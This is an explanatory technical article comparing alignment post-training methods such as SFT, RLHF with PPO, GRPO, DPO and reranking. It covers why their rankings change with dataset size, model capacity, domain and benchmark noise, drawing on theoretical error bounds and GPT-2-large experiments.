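# Why rankings of alignment techniques change with data, scale and domain

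## What is being compared, and what counts as a reversal?

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of writing to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). This model can continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to answer a question helpfully or to refuse a dangerous request. Alignment techniques are the further steps that give it such tendencies. In most of them, people compare responses, and developers use the comparisons to make the model more likely to produce the kind people prefer.

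Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, put 51 alignment techniques into a single codebase. Papers that compare a handful usually name a winner, but the winner often changes when someone repeats the comparison under different conditions. The order can change with more data, a larger model, a different task, or images instead of text. It can also seem to change because of noise. Telling these cases apart requires some precision about what each method does and how much benchmark scores vary.

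### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

The raw material is the preference pair: two responses to one prompt, with a label saying which is better. To get from labels to something a model can train on, most methods assume the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952 for ranking items by paired comparison. It gives every response a hidden score $r$, the reward, and makes the label depend only on the difference between two scores:

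$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r(A) - r(B)), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% predicted chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring response a 73% chance, and a lead of 3 gives it 95%. Adding 10 to the score of every response to a prompt changes none of these predictions, and the derivation of DPO below depends on this.

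Real labels are noisy. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, reports that labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. If every pair were equally hard and labelers judged independently, each would have picked the better response about 84% of the time, which corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 1.6.

### What goes into each method, and what comes out

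Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to imitate example responses to prompts by raising the probability of each next token in the example. It uses no preference pairs. InstructGPT used about 13,000 prompts for this step. Comparisons include SFT as a method in its own right, but most of the other methods also start from an SFT model. A frozen copy of that model then usually serves as the reference model, which later training has to stay close to.

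Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has two stages. The first takes preference pairs and produces an explicit reward model: a language model with an added output layer that scores a response with one number. Training minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ the preferred response and $y_l$ the other one. In other words, it looks for the scores that make the observed labels most probable under Bradley-Terry. InstructGPT had 33,000 prompts for this stage. Labelers ranked between four and nine responses to each, so one prompt yielded anywhere from 6 to 36 pairs.

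The second stage needs only prompts, with no human labels; InstructGPT used 31,000. The policy, meaning the model that generates responses, writes an answer and the reward model scores it. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), the usual reinforcement learning algorithm here, then makes the tokens in an answer more likely if it scored better than expected and less likely if it scored worse, with a cap that keeps each update small. Another network, the value model, estimates the expected score and is typically about as large as the policy. The stage produces a new policy, and the reward model can still be used for other purposes.

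GRPO (group relative policy optimization) removes the value model. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced it, has the policy generate a group of responses to the same prompt and scores each against the rest:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the policy writes four answers to a maths problem and one is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0. The right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero and the group provides no training signal. GRPO therefore depends on coverage, the probability that the base model produces a good response. Large groups help. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that GRPO often runs with far more samples per prompt than PPO, and the DeepSeekMath team used 64.

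The rewards in GRPO can come from a reward model or from a program that checks the final answer. *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026), a method for mathematical reasoning with tools, uses an answer checker and omits the penalty for diverging from the reference model. A result such as "GRPO beats DPO on maths" may therefore mean that training with an answer checker works better than training on preference pairs, which is a claim about data more than about algorithms.

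Direct preference optimization (DPO) takes the same preference pairs as the first stage of RLHF, plus the reference model, and returns a policy in one stage. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, designed it to need neither a separate reward model nor any sampling during training. Standard DPO is therefore offline: it learns from a fixed dataset. PPO and GRPO are online, since they learn from whatever the current policy generates. (An online variant of DPO also exists, which labels fresh pairs as training goes on.)

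Reranking, or best-of-N, does not train a policy. It samples N responses to a query from an existing model and returns the one that a scorer, usually an explicit reward model, rates highest. This requires generating N responses for every one the user receives. Rafailov and colleagues tested N up to 128 on a dialogue task and found that the gains levelled off. Reranking shows how good a reward model is without the complications of PPO, though it can do worse than plain fine-tuning if the scorer was trained on too few examples.

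### The objective that RLHF and DPO share

In its second stage, RLHF looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises, on average over prompts,

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the expected reward. The KL divergence in the second is the average, over responses that the policy generates, of $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$. It is zero when the policy matches the reference model and grows as the policy gives more probability to responses that are rare under the reference model. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty on this divergence. The penalty is necessary because the reward model is accurate only on text similar to its training data, and without it the policy can drift towards strange responses that score well.

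DPO comes from solving this problem exactly, for any reward function $r$. The derivation of Rafailov and colleagues is short:

1. Write out the KL term. The objective is now the average over $y\sim\pi$ of $r(x,y) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)}$. Dividing by $-\beta$ turns the task into minimising the average of $\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}r(x,y)$.
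2. Define a new policy $\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$, where $Z(x)$ is the sum of $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$ over all responses and makes the probabilities add up to one.
3. In terms of $\pi^*$, the quantity to minimise is $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\pi^*) - \log Z(x)$. The second part doesn't depend on $\pi$. The first is never negative and reaches zero only when the two policies are identical. So $\pi^*$ is the best policy.
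4. Take logarithms in step 2 and rearrange:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\big[\log \pi^*(y|x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x) + \log Z(x)\big]$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it sums over every possible response. But Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt, and $\beta\log Z(x)$ is the same for both, so it cancels. What remains, $\beta\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$, is the implicit reward: the score a policy defines through how much more likely it makes a response than the reference model does. DPO puts this score into the reward model's loss and trains the policy on it directly:

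$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)$$

Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B. The reference model gives each 50%, and A's reward is 1 higher than B's. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy gives A 73% and B 27%. The implicit rewards are $\log(0.73/0.5) \approx 0.38$ and $\log(0.27/0.5) \approx -0.62$, which differ by 1, the same as the true rewards. With $\beta = 0.1$, the default in the original DPO experiments, the odds on A rise to about 22,000 to 1.

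In principle, writing the reward this way doesn't rule out any reward functions. Rafailov and colleagues proved that if the reference model gives every response nonzero probability, every reward function equals the implicit reward of some policy plus a constant for each prompt. These constants don't change the preferences or the best policy.

*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (Shi, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives ideal conditions under which RLHF and DPO both reach the best attainable value of their shared objective. The conditions are that preferences follow Bradley-Terry, the reward model can represent the true reward, the policy model can represent the best policy, the data are unlimited, and the optimisation is exact.

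Any lasting gap between the two methods must then come from a condition that fails. The model may be unable to represent the true reward or the best policy, which is called misspecification, and Shi and colleagues show that the winner can then depend on which of these it cannot represent. The data may be finite, and *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) derives sample-size bounds that differ for the two methods. Or the optimiser may stop before it reaches the optimum. These conditions depend on the dataset, the model and the task, not only on the method, which is a good reason not to expect a permanent ranking.

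But the equivalence covers only RLHF and DPO. SFT doesn't optimise this objective, GRPO without a KL penalty optimises a different one, and reranking doesn't change the policy. For these methods, the derivation gives no reason to expect a tie, even in the ideal case.

### A reversal is a crossing of two curves

*The Shape of Learning Curves* (Viering and Loog, 2021) defines a learning curve as a method's expected error on new data, averaged over random training sets of a given size and plotted against that size. When two methods' curves cross, one method is better with few examples and the other with many, a change in ranking that no single-number summary can show.

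The learning curves of ordinary classifiers often cross. Viering and Loog describe a comparison of logistic regression (a simple model) with decision trees (a more flexible one), in which the curves crossed on 15 of 36 datasets. The trees did better on large samples and logistic regression on small ones. Some papers have suggested that learning curves do not cross, but Viering and Loog relay a suspicion that one of these papers used datasets too small to reach the crossing point.

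Crossings also make it harder to choose a method from small training runs. *LCDB 1.1* (2025), a database of learning curves, tests successive halving, a procedure that trains all candidates on a small sample, drops the weaker ones and gives the rest more data. The procedure almost always ended with the best or second-best learner when choosing among five whose curves rarely cross, but did so less often with five whose curves often cross. Picking an alignment technique from a small pilot run likewise assumes that the early ranking will hold in the full run.

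A ranking reversal occurs when alignment method A beats method B in one setting and loses to it in another, and both differences are larger than noise can explain. If A leads by ten points on a small model and by one point on a large one, its lead has shrunk but the ranking has not reversed. The smaller lead may well matter to whoever pays for the training.

The settings can differ along several axes, which are easily confused. A learning curve, strictly speaking, plots performance against the number of training examples. Model size is a separate axis, and the policy and the reward model can differ in size (InstructGPT paired a policy of 175 billion parameters with a reward model of 6 billion). Compute is another. When Li trained models of 1.5 billion parameters, a variant of GRPO took about six times as long as SFT, so comparing techniques at equal model size does not mean comparing them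 at equal compute. Reranking shifts much of its computation from training to use. Settings can also differ in domain, such as summarisation, dialogue or maths, and in medium, such as text, images, speech or the movements of a robot. Domains and media have no natural order, so no curve can be drawn between them, and a "crossing" just means that a different technique leads in each of two settings.

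We can't infer how a ranking changes along one axis from how it changes along another. For example, DPO might overtake PPO as the dataset grows from 1,000 pairs to 100,000, but not as the model grows from 7 billion parameters to 70 billion. Tuning alone can also cause a reversal. Viering and Loog point out that the best hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate, or $\beta$ in DPO) can depend strongly on the amount of data, so a method tuned at only one dataset size may look worse at other sizes than it would if it were retuned.

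### How large a gap has to be

A benchmark is a sample of questions, and another sample of the same kind would give a somewhat different score. For questions marked right or wrong, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of an accuracy $p$ on $N$ questions as

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{N}}$$

GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems that many of these comparisons use, has 1,319 test questions. At 80% accuracy, the standard error of a score is $\sqrt{0.8\times 0.2/1319}$, or about 1.1 percentage points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large, or about 1.6 points. The difference must be 1.96 times its standard error, or about 3 points, to be statistically significant at the usual 95% confidence level. On HumanEval, a coding benchmark with only 164 problems, two scores near 50% must differ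 by about 11 points.

Comparing the methods question by question can detect smaller differences. Both usually answer the same questions and tend to find the same ones hard, so much of the luck is shared and cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. Suppose only A is right on 60 GSM8K questions, only B is right on 40, and they agree on the rest. A leads by 1.5 points, half of what the independent test requires, but the standard error of the paired difference is only about 0.76 points, so the lead just passes the paired test. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that controlled experiments can detect differences several times smaller this way. However, a paired test needs the answers to individual questions, or at least how strongly the two sets of scores correlate, and a table of averages gives neither.

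Training adds noise beyond that from the choice of test questions, because two runs of one method with different random seeds produce different models. Li trained a model of 3 billion parameters with DPO twice, changing only the seed, and got 16.5% and 12.4% on GSM8K. If seeds add a spread of 2 points to the 1.1 points from the questions, two single runs must differ by more than 6 points before the gap can be distinguished from noise. Reducing the noise from seeds takes more training runs, not more test questions.

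Published error bars also tend to omit some sources of error. Some benchmarks include several questions about the same passage, and treating these as independent understates the error. On one reading-comprehension test, Miller found that the correct error bar was three times as large as the naive one. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 result by Messing that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small. The 3-point rule is therefore best read as a minimum.

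### Tied methods swap places half the time

Suppose two methods are exactly equally good. One of them will still come out ahead on any given benchmark, and which one is a coin toss. Run the comparison in a second setting and toss again. A leads and then B with probability 1/4, B leads and then A with probability 1/4, so the order changes half the time. (This assumes that the noise in the two settings is independent. If both use the same test questions, some luck may carry over and the order will repeat a little more often.)

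Chance reversals become more likely as the number of settings or methods grows. Two equally good methods keep the same order across four model sizes only one time in eight. With five equally good methods and two settings, the winner changes 80% of the time, and the full ranking stays the same only one time in 120.

In Li's study, for example, the scores of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters spread over 19.3 points on GSM8K. On MATH, a harder benchmark of 5,000 competition problems, the same five models all scored near 27%, within 0.54 points of each other. Li describes the ranking as inverted, since the first-placed method fell to fourth and the last rose to second. But each MATH score has a standard error of about 0.63 points, so two independent scores would have to differ by about 1.7 points to be significantly different. Even if the methods' answers correlated at 0.9 from question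 to question, the gap between the best and the worst would fall just short of significance. The results show that a large spread on one benchmark vanished on another, but they don't establish any order on MATH.

The same study also found a change in order that noise cannot explain. SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses no reference model, trailed SFT on GSM8K by 15.7 points at 1.5 billion parameters and led it by 9.4 at 7 billion. Both gaps are several times the minimum. Model size may not be the cause, because it is rarely the only difference between two such experiments.

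Requiring a clear gap on both sides will miss some real reversals. Close to the point where two curves cross, the methods are nearly equal, and no benchmark of ordinary size can show which is ahead. Detecting a reversal therefore requires measurements well to either side of the crossing, and finding no significant difference at two neighbouring sizes does not show that the curves never cross.

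## Why can the amount of data decide between RLHF and DPO?

Long before anyone aligned a language model, *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Ng and Jordan, 2001) explained why the learning curves of naive Bayes and logistic regression can cross. Both classifiers sort examples into two classes with a linear rule. Naive Bayes gets its rule by counting how often each feature occurs in each class, as if the features were independent, while logistic regression looks directly for the rule that makes the fewest mistakes.

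With unlimited data, logistic regression does at least as well as naive Bayes, because it converges to the best linear classifier and naive Bayes may converge to a worse one. But to get close to its final error, logistic regression needs a number of examples proportional to the number of features. Naive Bayes can get close to its own final error with a number proportional only to the logarithm of the number of features, if most features carry some information about the class. So naive Bayes tends to do better on small training sets and logistic regression on large ones, and experiments on 15 datasets supported this.

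The comparison of decision trees with logistic regression on 36 datasets, mentioned earlier, comes from *Tree Induction vs. Logistic Regression* (Perlich, Provost and Simonoff, 2003). A previous large study had found logistic regression more accurate than C4.5, a standard program for learning trees. Perlich and colleagues attributed this at least partly to that study's small datasets. Their own datasets had up to two million examples, and trees often did better on the larger ones. Trees also did better where the signal was easy to separate from the noise.

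In the naive Bayes example, one method learns faster and the other eventually reaches a lower error. RLHF and DPO reach the same optimum under ideal conditions, so if their ranking changes as data grows, it must be because one learns faster or because one of those conditions fails. Theoretical results exist for both cases.

### Two error bounds that cross

Nika and colleagues derive how fast each method's error falls in a simplified model. The true reward is a weighted sum of $d_R$ features of the prompt and response. The policy gives each response a score, a weighted sum of $d_P$ features, and its probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of these scores. Labels follow Bradley-Terry, and both methods find the exact optimum of their losses. The error is the average true reward that the trained policy loses compared with the best possible policy. With $n$ preference pairs, it is of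 order

$$\text{RLHF: } \sqrt{\frac{d_R}{n}} \qquad\qquad \text{DPO: } \frac{d_P}{\beta n}$$

The different powers of $n$ come from how each proof converts error in the learned weights into lost reward. Both methods learn their weights by what is effectively logistic regression on the preference pairs, and the error in those weights shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$. The RLHF proof bounds the lost reward by the error in the learned reward function, which shrinks at the same rate.

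The DPO proof compares the trained policy with the policy that maximises the KL-penalised objective. Near the maximum of a smooth objective, the shortfall is proportional to the square of the error in the weights, so here it shrinks like $1/n$. The $\beta$ appears because DPO's loss depends on $\beta$ times the weights, which makes the error in the weights proportional to $1/\beta$. Squaring that error gives $1/\beta^2$, and the objective multiplies this by $\beta$, leaving a factor of $1/\beta$.

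To find where the curves cross, set the two errors equal and square both sides:

$$\frac{d_R}{n} = \frac{d_P^2}{\beta^2 n^2} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad n = \frac{d_P^2}{\beta^2 d_R}$$

With 1,000 features on each side and $\beta = 0.1$, this gives $1{,}000{,}000 / (0.01 \times 1{,}000)$, or 100,000 pairs.

| Preference pairs | RLHF error | DPO error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.32 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
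| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

RLHF is ahead by a factor of about three at 10,000 pairs, and DPO by the same factor at a million. (Rewards in this model lie between 0 and 1, so an error of 1.0 is no guarantee at all.)

With a simpler reward, the curves cross at a larger number of pairs. If the reward depends on 100 features and the policy still needs 1,000, they cross at a million pairs. A more complicated policy has an even stronger effect, because the number of pairs grows with the square of $d_P$. Nika and colleagues expect such a mismatch in sequential decision problems, where a simple reward can require a complicated policy.

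The 100,000 figure is not a forecast, because the calculation drops constant factors that depend on how large the rewards can be and how evenly the preference pairs cover the features. The crossing point scales with the square of the ratio of the two constants, so if one is ten times the other, the crossing moves to 1,000 pairs or ten million, depending on which is larger. The DPO bound also holds only above a minimum number of pairs, which rises as $\beta$ falls, so it may not apply to the 10,000-pair row.

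Nobody knows what $d_P$ should be for a language model. If $d_P$ and $d_R$ both equaled the number of parameters in a 7-billion-parameter model, the crossing would be at 700 billion pairs, whereas InstructGPT's reward model used 33,000 prompts. Nika and colleagues say that language models usually have fewer examples than dimensions, which puts them on the side of the crossing where RLHF does better.

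### Tuning β removes DPO's lead

The bounds above also leave out a regularisation term, the reward lost to the KL penalty, which doesn't shrink as the dataset grows. This term is at most $\beta K$, where $K$ is the KL divergence of the best policy from the reference model. DPO's lead on large datasets depends on this term being about the same for both methods.

It needn't be. RLHF's statistical error doesn't contain $\beta$, so in this model RLHF can lower $\beta$ almost to zero and avoid the cost. DPO can't, because $d_P/(\beta n)$ grows without limit as $\beta$ shrinks. The best DPO can do is to balance the two terms:

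$$\beta K = \frac{d_P}{\beta n} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \beta = \sqrt{\frac{d_P}{K n}}$$

With $K = 1$ and 1,000 features, the best $\beta$ is 0.32 at 10,000 pairs, 0.1 at 100,000 and 0.03 at a million. With these values, DPO's statistical error is also 0.32, 0.1 and 0.03, which matches the RLHF column of the table. Both errors now shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so they don't cross. The ranking then depends only on how $d_R$ compares with $d_P$, which is the same at every dataset size.

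The lower bound that Nika and colleagues use for RLHF comes from a theorem about every method that learns from the same preference pairs, including DPO. In the worst case, no method can get its total lost reward below the order of $\sqrt{d_R/n}$. DPO's faster rate at fixed $\beta$ describes only the part of its error that shrinks as the number of pairs grows. The reward lost to the penalty remains, and with $\beta = 0.1$ and $K = 1$ it can be as large as 0.1, ten times DPO's statistical error at a million pairs.

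So if an experimenter keeps $\beta$ at 0.1 while the dataset grows, DPO could overtake RLHF, or level off below it, more because of $\beta$ than because of the methods. This is an example of the problem Viering and Loog warn about with hyperparameters tuned at a single dataset size.

The number of training steps can also affect the comparison. In these bounds, each step of gradient descent multiplies the remaining optimisation error in the reward model's weights by about $1 - 1/n$, and the error in DPO's weights by about $1 - \beta/n$. At $\beta = 0.1$, DPO would need ten times as many steps for the same reduction, and both methods need more steps as the dataset size $n$ grows. Training for a fixed number of steps could therefore hide some of the benefit of extra data, especially for DPO.

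### What happens when a model cannot represent the answer

More data doesn't help RLHF learn a reward that its model can't represent. Nika and colleagues consider a true reward that no weighted sum of the features matches exactly. If the closest one is off by up to 0.05, the RLHF bound gains an extra 0.1 at every dataset size. DPO never fits a separate reward model, and the corresponding term in its bound shrinks as $\beta$ decreases. In this case, DPO keeps an advantage on large datasets even after tuning because its final error is lower, which is also why logistic regression has an advantage over naive Bayes.

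Shi and colleagues treat misspecification more generally. They assume unlimited data and exact optimisation, allow any class of models, and judge RLHF and DPO by the KL-penalised objective that both try to maximise. They distinguish four cases.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy model can represent the best policy** | Tie, at the optimum | DPO at least as good |
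| **Policy model cannot** | RLHF at least as good | Either can win |

A toy problem from their proofs shows why. A prompt has two good responses, each with a reward of 12, and one bad response with a reward of 0. The reference model gives each of the three a probability of one third, and $\beta = 1$. The ideal policy splits nearly all its probability between the two good responses and scores about 11.6 on the penalised objective, compared with 8 for the reference model.

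In the first case, the policy model is too weak. Its features place the bad response exactly halfway between the two good ones, so the log-probability of the bad response is always the average of theirs. The policy can therefore make the bad response less likely only by favouring one good response over the other, and a further limit caps that preference at about 55 to 1. RLHF has the correct reward and searches for the best policy within these limits. The policy it finds reaches the cap, giving 87% probability to one good response and 12% to the bad one, and scores 9.9.

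DPO instead fits the comparisons. The comparison between the two good responses favours making them equally likely. The comparison of the first good response with the bad one pulls towards the first, and the comparison of the second with the bad one pulls equally hard the other way. These two pulls would cancel even if the bad response were worse, so DPO returns the reference model, which still gives the bad response a third of the probability.

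Giving DPO fresher data by switching to online DPO doesn't help here. Shi and colleagues prove that it ends at the same uniform policy, even with a sampling scheme designed to bring its loss close to the true objective.

If the weaknesses are swapped, the policy can represent any distribution, but the explicit reward model has to score the bad response halfway between the good ones. The same cancellation now happens in the reward model, which learns to give all three responses the same score. RLHF then optimises only the penalty, so it returns the reference model and stays at 8. DPO fits the comparisons exactly and reaches 11.6.

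When the reward model and the policy are both too weak, the result depends on how each is limited. If the explicit reward model can represent exactly the same rewards as the policy's implicit reward, RLHF and DPO tie because they fit the same functions to the same labels with the same loss. Online DPO can beat both in this case.

Changing the rewards to 24, 12 and 0, while keeping the halfway restriction on both models, shows how. Training on the comparison of the second response with the third still pushes down the probability of the first, and ordinary DPO stops where the first is about 4.5 times as likely as the second. Online DPO draws its pairs from the current policy, so pairs without the first response become rare as that response becomes more common. Those pairs then have less effect, and the policy reaches the cap of 55 to 1. Online DPO scores about 20.3, against 15.6 for the other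 two methods.

If one class of rewards is larger than the other, there is no general rule for whether RLHF or DPO does better. A richer reward model can even hurt RLHF. In one construction, the learned reward exaggerates the gap between good and bad responses, so RLHF pushes a restricted policy too far.

Comparing model sizes is not enough to decide which case applies, because the reward model and the policy have different things to learn. Shi and colleagues argue that the policy's task is harder, so a small reward model may be good enough where a policy of the same size would not be. They connect this with the generation-verification gap, the idea that recognising a good response can be easier than producing one. InstructGPT's reward model was far smaller than its policy, but this difference alone does not show that the reward model was weak or that DPO would have an advantage.

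### DPO has to learn a more complicated function

A reward model reads a finished response and gives it one score. A policy writes one token at a time, so at each step it has to take account of what is likely to follow. Shi and colleagues write the value that the best policy attaches to a partial response as

$$q(\text{prefix}) = \beta \log\, \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\text{ref}}}\, e^{\,q(\text{prefix}+s)/\beta}$$

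where $s$ is the next token, drawn from the reference model. For a complete response, $q$ is simply the reward. The formula is a kind of average over continuations that leans towards the good ones.

An example is a two-token response whose reward is 1 if the second token is good and 0 otherwise. The first token can be A or B and doesn't directly affect the reward. The reference model writes a good second token 90% of the time after A, but only 10% of the time after B. With $\beta = 0.1$, the formula gives about 0.99 for A and 0.77 for B, so the best policy raises the odds of A over B by a factor of about nine. A reward model only has to learn that the reward depends on the second token. DPO's policy also has to learn how the reference model behaves after every possible first token.

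This matters most when the reward is simple. In the formal version, a response again has two tokens. Each has $d$ features, but only $k$ of them affect the reward for the first token. A reward model that exploits this sparsity has far fewer weights to find. The policy can't exploit it, because its target also contains the value of the second token, which in general depends on all $d$ features. After $n$ preference pairs, the average squared errors of the explicit and implicit rewards are of order

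$$\text{explicit: } \frac{k\log d}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{implicit: } \frac{d}{n}$$

With 1,000 features of which 10 matter, $k\log d$ is about 69, so the explicit reward model needs roughly a fourteenth as many pairs as DPO for the same accuracy. Neither model is misspecified and both have the same number of features, so the difference comes entirely from what each has to learn.

In practice, the advantage may be smaller than a factor of 14. Shi and colleagues cite a measurement in which a good reward model, built on the frozen features of a pretrained reward model, used between 4.2% and 7.5% of those features. At 1,000 features, that is 42 to 75, which reduces the advantage to a factor of between 2 and 3.5, again ignoring constants.

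The proof also has conditions that narrow its reach:

- It gives the reward model the correct weights for the second token, so only the first token's weights remain to be learned.
- The $k\log d/n$ rate requires an estimator that allows at most $k$ nonzero weights. Finding the best such set by brute force means checking every choice of 10 features out of 1,000, about $2.6\times10^{23}$ of them.
- The guarantee that DPO can't do better than $d/n$ applies only once $n$ is of order $d^2$, which here is a million pairs.

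A practical alternative to the exhaustive search penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values, but its guaranteed error is only of order $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. At a million pairs that is about 0.008, worse than ordinary DPO's guarantee of 0.001. The practical method has the better guarantee only below about 14,500 pairs, where the lower limit on DPO's error doesn't apply. The gap is therefore proven only for the exhaustive search. Standard reward models use neither method and would have to find the simple structure through ordinary training.

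The gap in reward accuracy provably carries over to the trained policies, but only for some dataset sizes. Shi and colleagues show that RLHF's loss on the shared objective is at most of order $\sqrt{kd\log d/n}$ and that DPO's can be at least of order $d^2/n$. With the same feature counts, $d = 1{,}000$ and $k = 10$, these bounds guarantee an advantage for RLHF between about one million and 14 million pairs. Above that, DPO's lower bound is below RLHF's upper bound, so the bounds no longer show which method is better.

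### The tests on GPT-2-large

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter language model from 2019. They used PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that labels which response in each pair is better and, separately, which is safer. They treated an existing reward model for harmlessness as the true reward, so they could score every policy exactly. They ran each experiment with three seeds.

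The policy was weakened by freezing the first half of its layers. The reward model was weakened by freezing everything except the last layer block and the output layer that produces the score. For a strong reward model, RLHF used the true reward itself. These runs used the online variant of DPO.

RLHF did better than DPO with a weak policy and a strong reward model, and worse with a strong policy and a weak reward model. It also did worse when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the reward model being too weak. When both were strong, they multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, and RLHF's lead over online DPO grew with the multiplier. This also fits the theory, in which online DPO's loss follows the true objective less closely as the range of rewards grows.

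The winner changed with the capacity of the two models, as predicted, but capacity may not be the only cause. The weak reward model learned from a fixed dataset of at most 9,000 pairs, while online DPO received exact preference probabilities from the true reward for newly generated responses. Some of DPO's advantage in that condition could come from better data.

The RLHF runs also replaced PPO with a method that trains the policy so that the difference between its implicit rewards for two sampled responses matches the difference between the reward model's scores for them. This method is more stable than PPO and closer to the exact optimisation in the theorems, but it removes difficulties that a PPO run would have. Large trials comparing PPO with DPO are a better guide to those difficulties.

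In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues trained explicit reward models and DPO policies on datasets of 1,000 to 9,000 pairs, once with the "better" labels and once with the "safer" ones, and compared the explicit rewards with DPO's implicit rewards. The explicit reward models were more data-efficient on both sets of labels, and their advantage grew as the amount of data decreased.

The curves didn't cross, so RLHF's lead changed size but didn't reverse. Both theories predict this pattern for small datasets. In the bounds of Nika and colleagues, RLHF's advantage grows as $n$ falls below the crossing point, and in the sparse problem the difference between $d/n$ and $k\log d/n$ also grows as $n$ falls. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, or whether DPO would have caught up with more data. The largest dataset had 9,000 pairs, less than a tenth of the 100,000 at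 which the curves cross in the worked example, and that figure was only an illustration.

The comparison also looked at rewards, not the responses the resulting policies would write. How the two kinds of reward judge unfamiliar text is a separate question. There was little tuning, and on the full set of safety labels the explicit reward model trained for six passes over the data instead of the usual three.

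### Why the two papers disagree about large datasets

Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO tends to win when $n$ is much larger than $d$, if $\beta$ stays fixed. Shi and colleagues prove an advantage for RLHF when $n$ is of order $d^2$, which is also larger than $d$. Both can be right because they make different assumptions and measure different things.

One difference is that the first paper's reward learner has to estimate all $d_R$ weights, while the second's assumes a sparse reward, in which most weights are zero. Replacing $d_R$ in the crossing formula with $k\log d$, which is 69 in the example, roughly adjusts for this and moves the crossing from 100,000 pairs to about 1.4 million. A sparse reward would therefore extend RLHF's lead to much larger datasets even within the first paper's framework.

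The two papers also measure performance differently. Nika and colleagues compare policies by their true reward alone, so any reward lost by staying close to the reference model counts against a policy. Shi and colleagues include the KL penalty in the score, so a policy that makes the best trade-off between reward and closeness has zero error. They argue that this is fairer because both methods are designed to maximise that score. The formulas are also in different units, because $k\log d/n$ is a squared error in the reward, whereas $\sqrt{d_R/n}$ is an amount of lost reward. Comparing them directly makes RLHF's improvement look larger than it is.

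There is also reason to doubt the crossing in the worked example. If the reward model and the policy have the same 1,000 features, the explicit reward is a weighted sum of those features, and so is DPO's implicit reward, apart from a constant for each prompt. Both methods then fit the same function to the same labels with the same loss. If $\beta$ is also the same and the optimisation is exact, they return the same policy at every dataset size. Shi and colleagues also note that the methods need equal amounts of data in this plain linear setting.

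Two identical policies can have error bounds that cross because the bounds describe worst cases, and each proof constructs a different one. The formula $n = d_P^2/(\beta^2 d_R)$ therefore gives the amount of data at which the two guarantees cross. The methods' actual learning curves need not cross there, or at all.

The better theoretical case for a real crossing combines sparsity with a weak reward model. If the true reward is nearly simple but has some detail that the reward model can't represent, RLHF could learn the simple part from few examples and then stop improving, while DPO learned more slowly but ended up ahead, the same pattern as with naive Bayes. If instead the policy model were weak and the reward model adequate, RLHF would learn faster and also end up ahead, so more data would not reverse the order. The GPT-2-large experiments varied capacity and data separately, so they didn't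 test either combination.

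## Do explicit reward models judge unfamiliar responses better than implicit ones?

In the GPT-2-large experiments, explicit reward models learned more from few examples than implicit ones did. But in use, reward models often have to score text unlike their training data. As PPO changes the policy, the policy's responses drift away from the ones that people compared. Developers also apply reward models to new subjects, or use them to rerank the answers of a different model. If unfamiliar text affects the accuracy of explicit and implicit reward models differently, their ranking could depend on the text they score.

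Reward models are usually judged by their accuracy on new preference pairs, which is the share of pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. A test is in-distribution if its pairs come from the same source as the training data. Otherwise, the test involves a distribution shift.

### A small gap that appears on other datasets

Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024), in *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, compared explicit and implicit reward models using Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B. They trained each model on one of three preference datasets: HH-RLHF or Chatbot Arena, both labelled by humans, or UltraFeedback, labelled by GPT-4. They then tested it on held-out pairs from the same dataset and on five other datasets, including one of summaries and one of long answers to questions.

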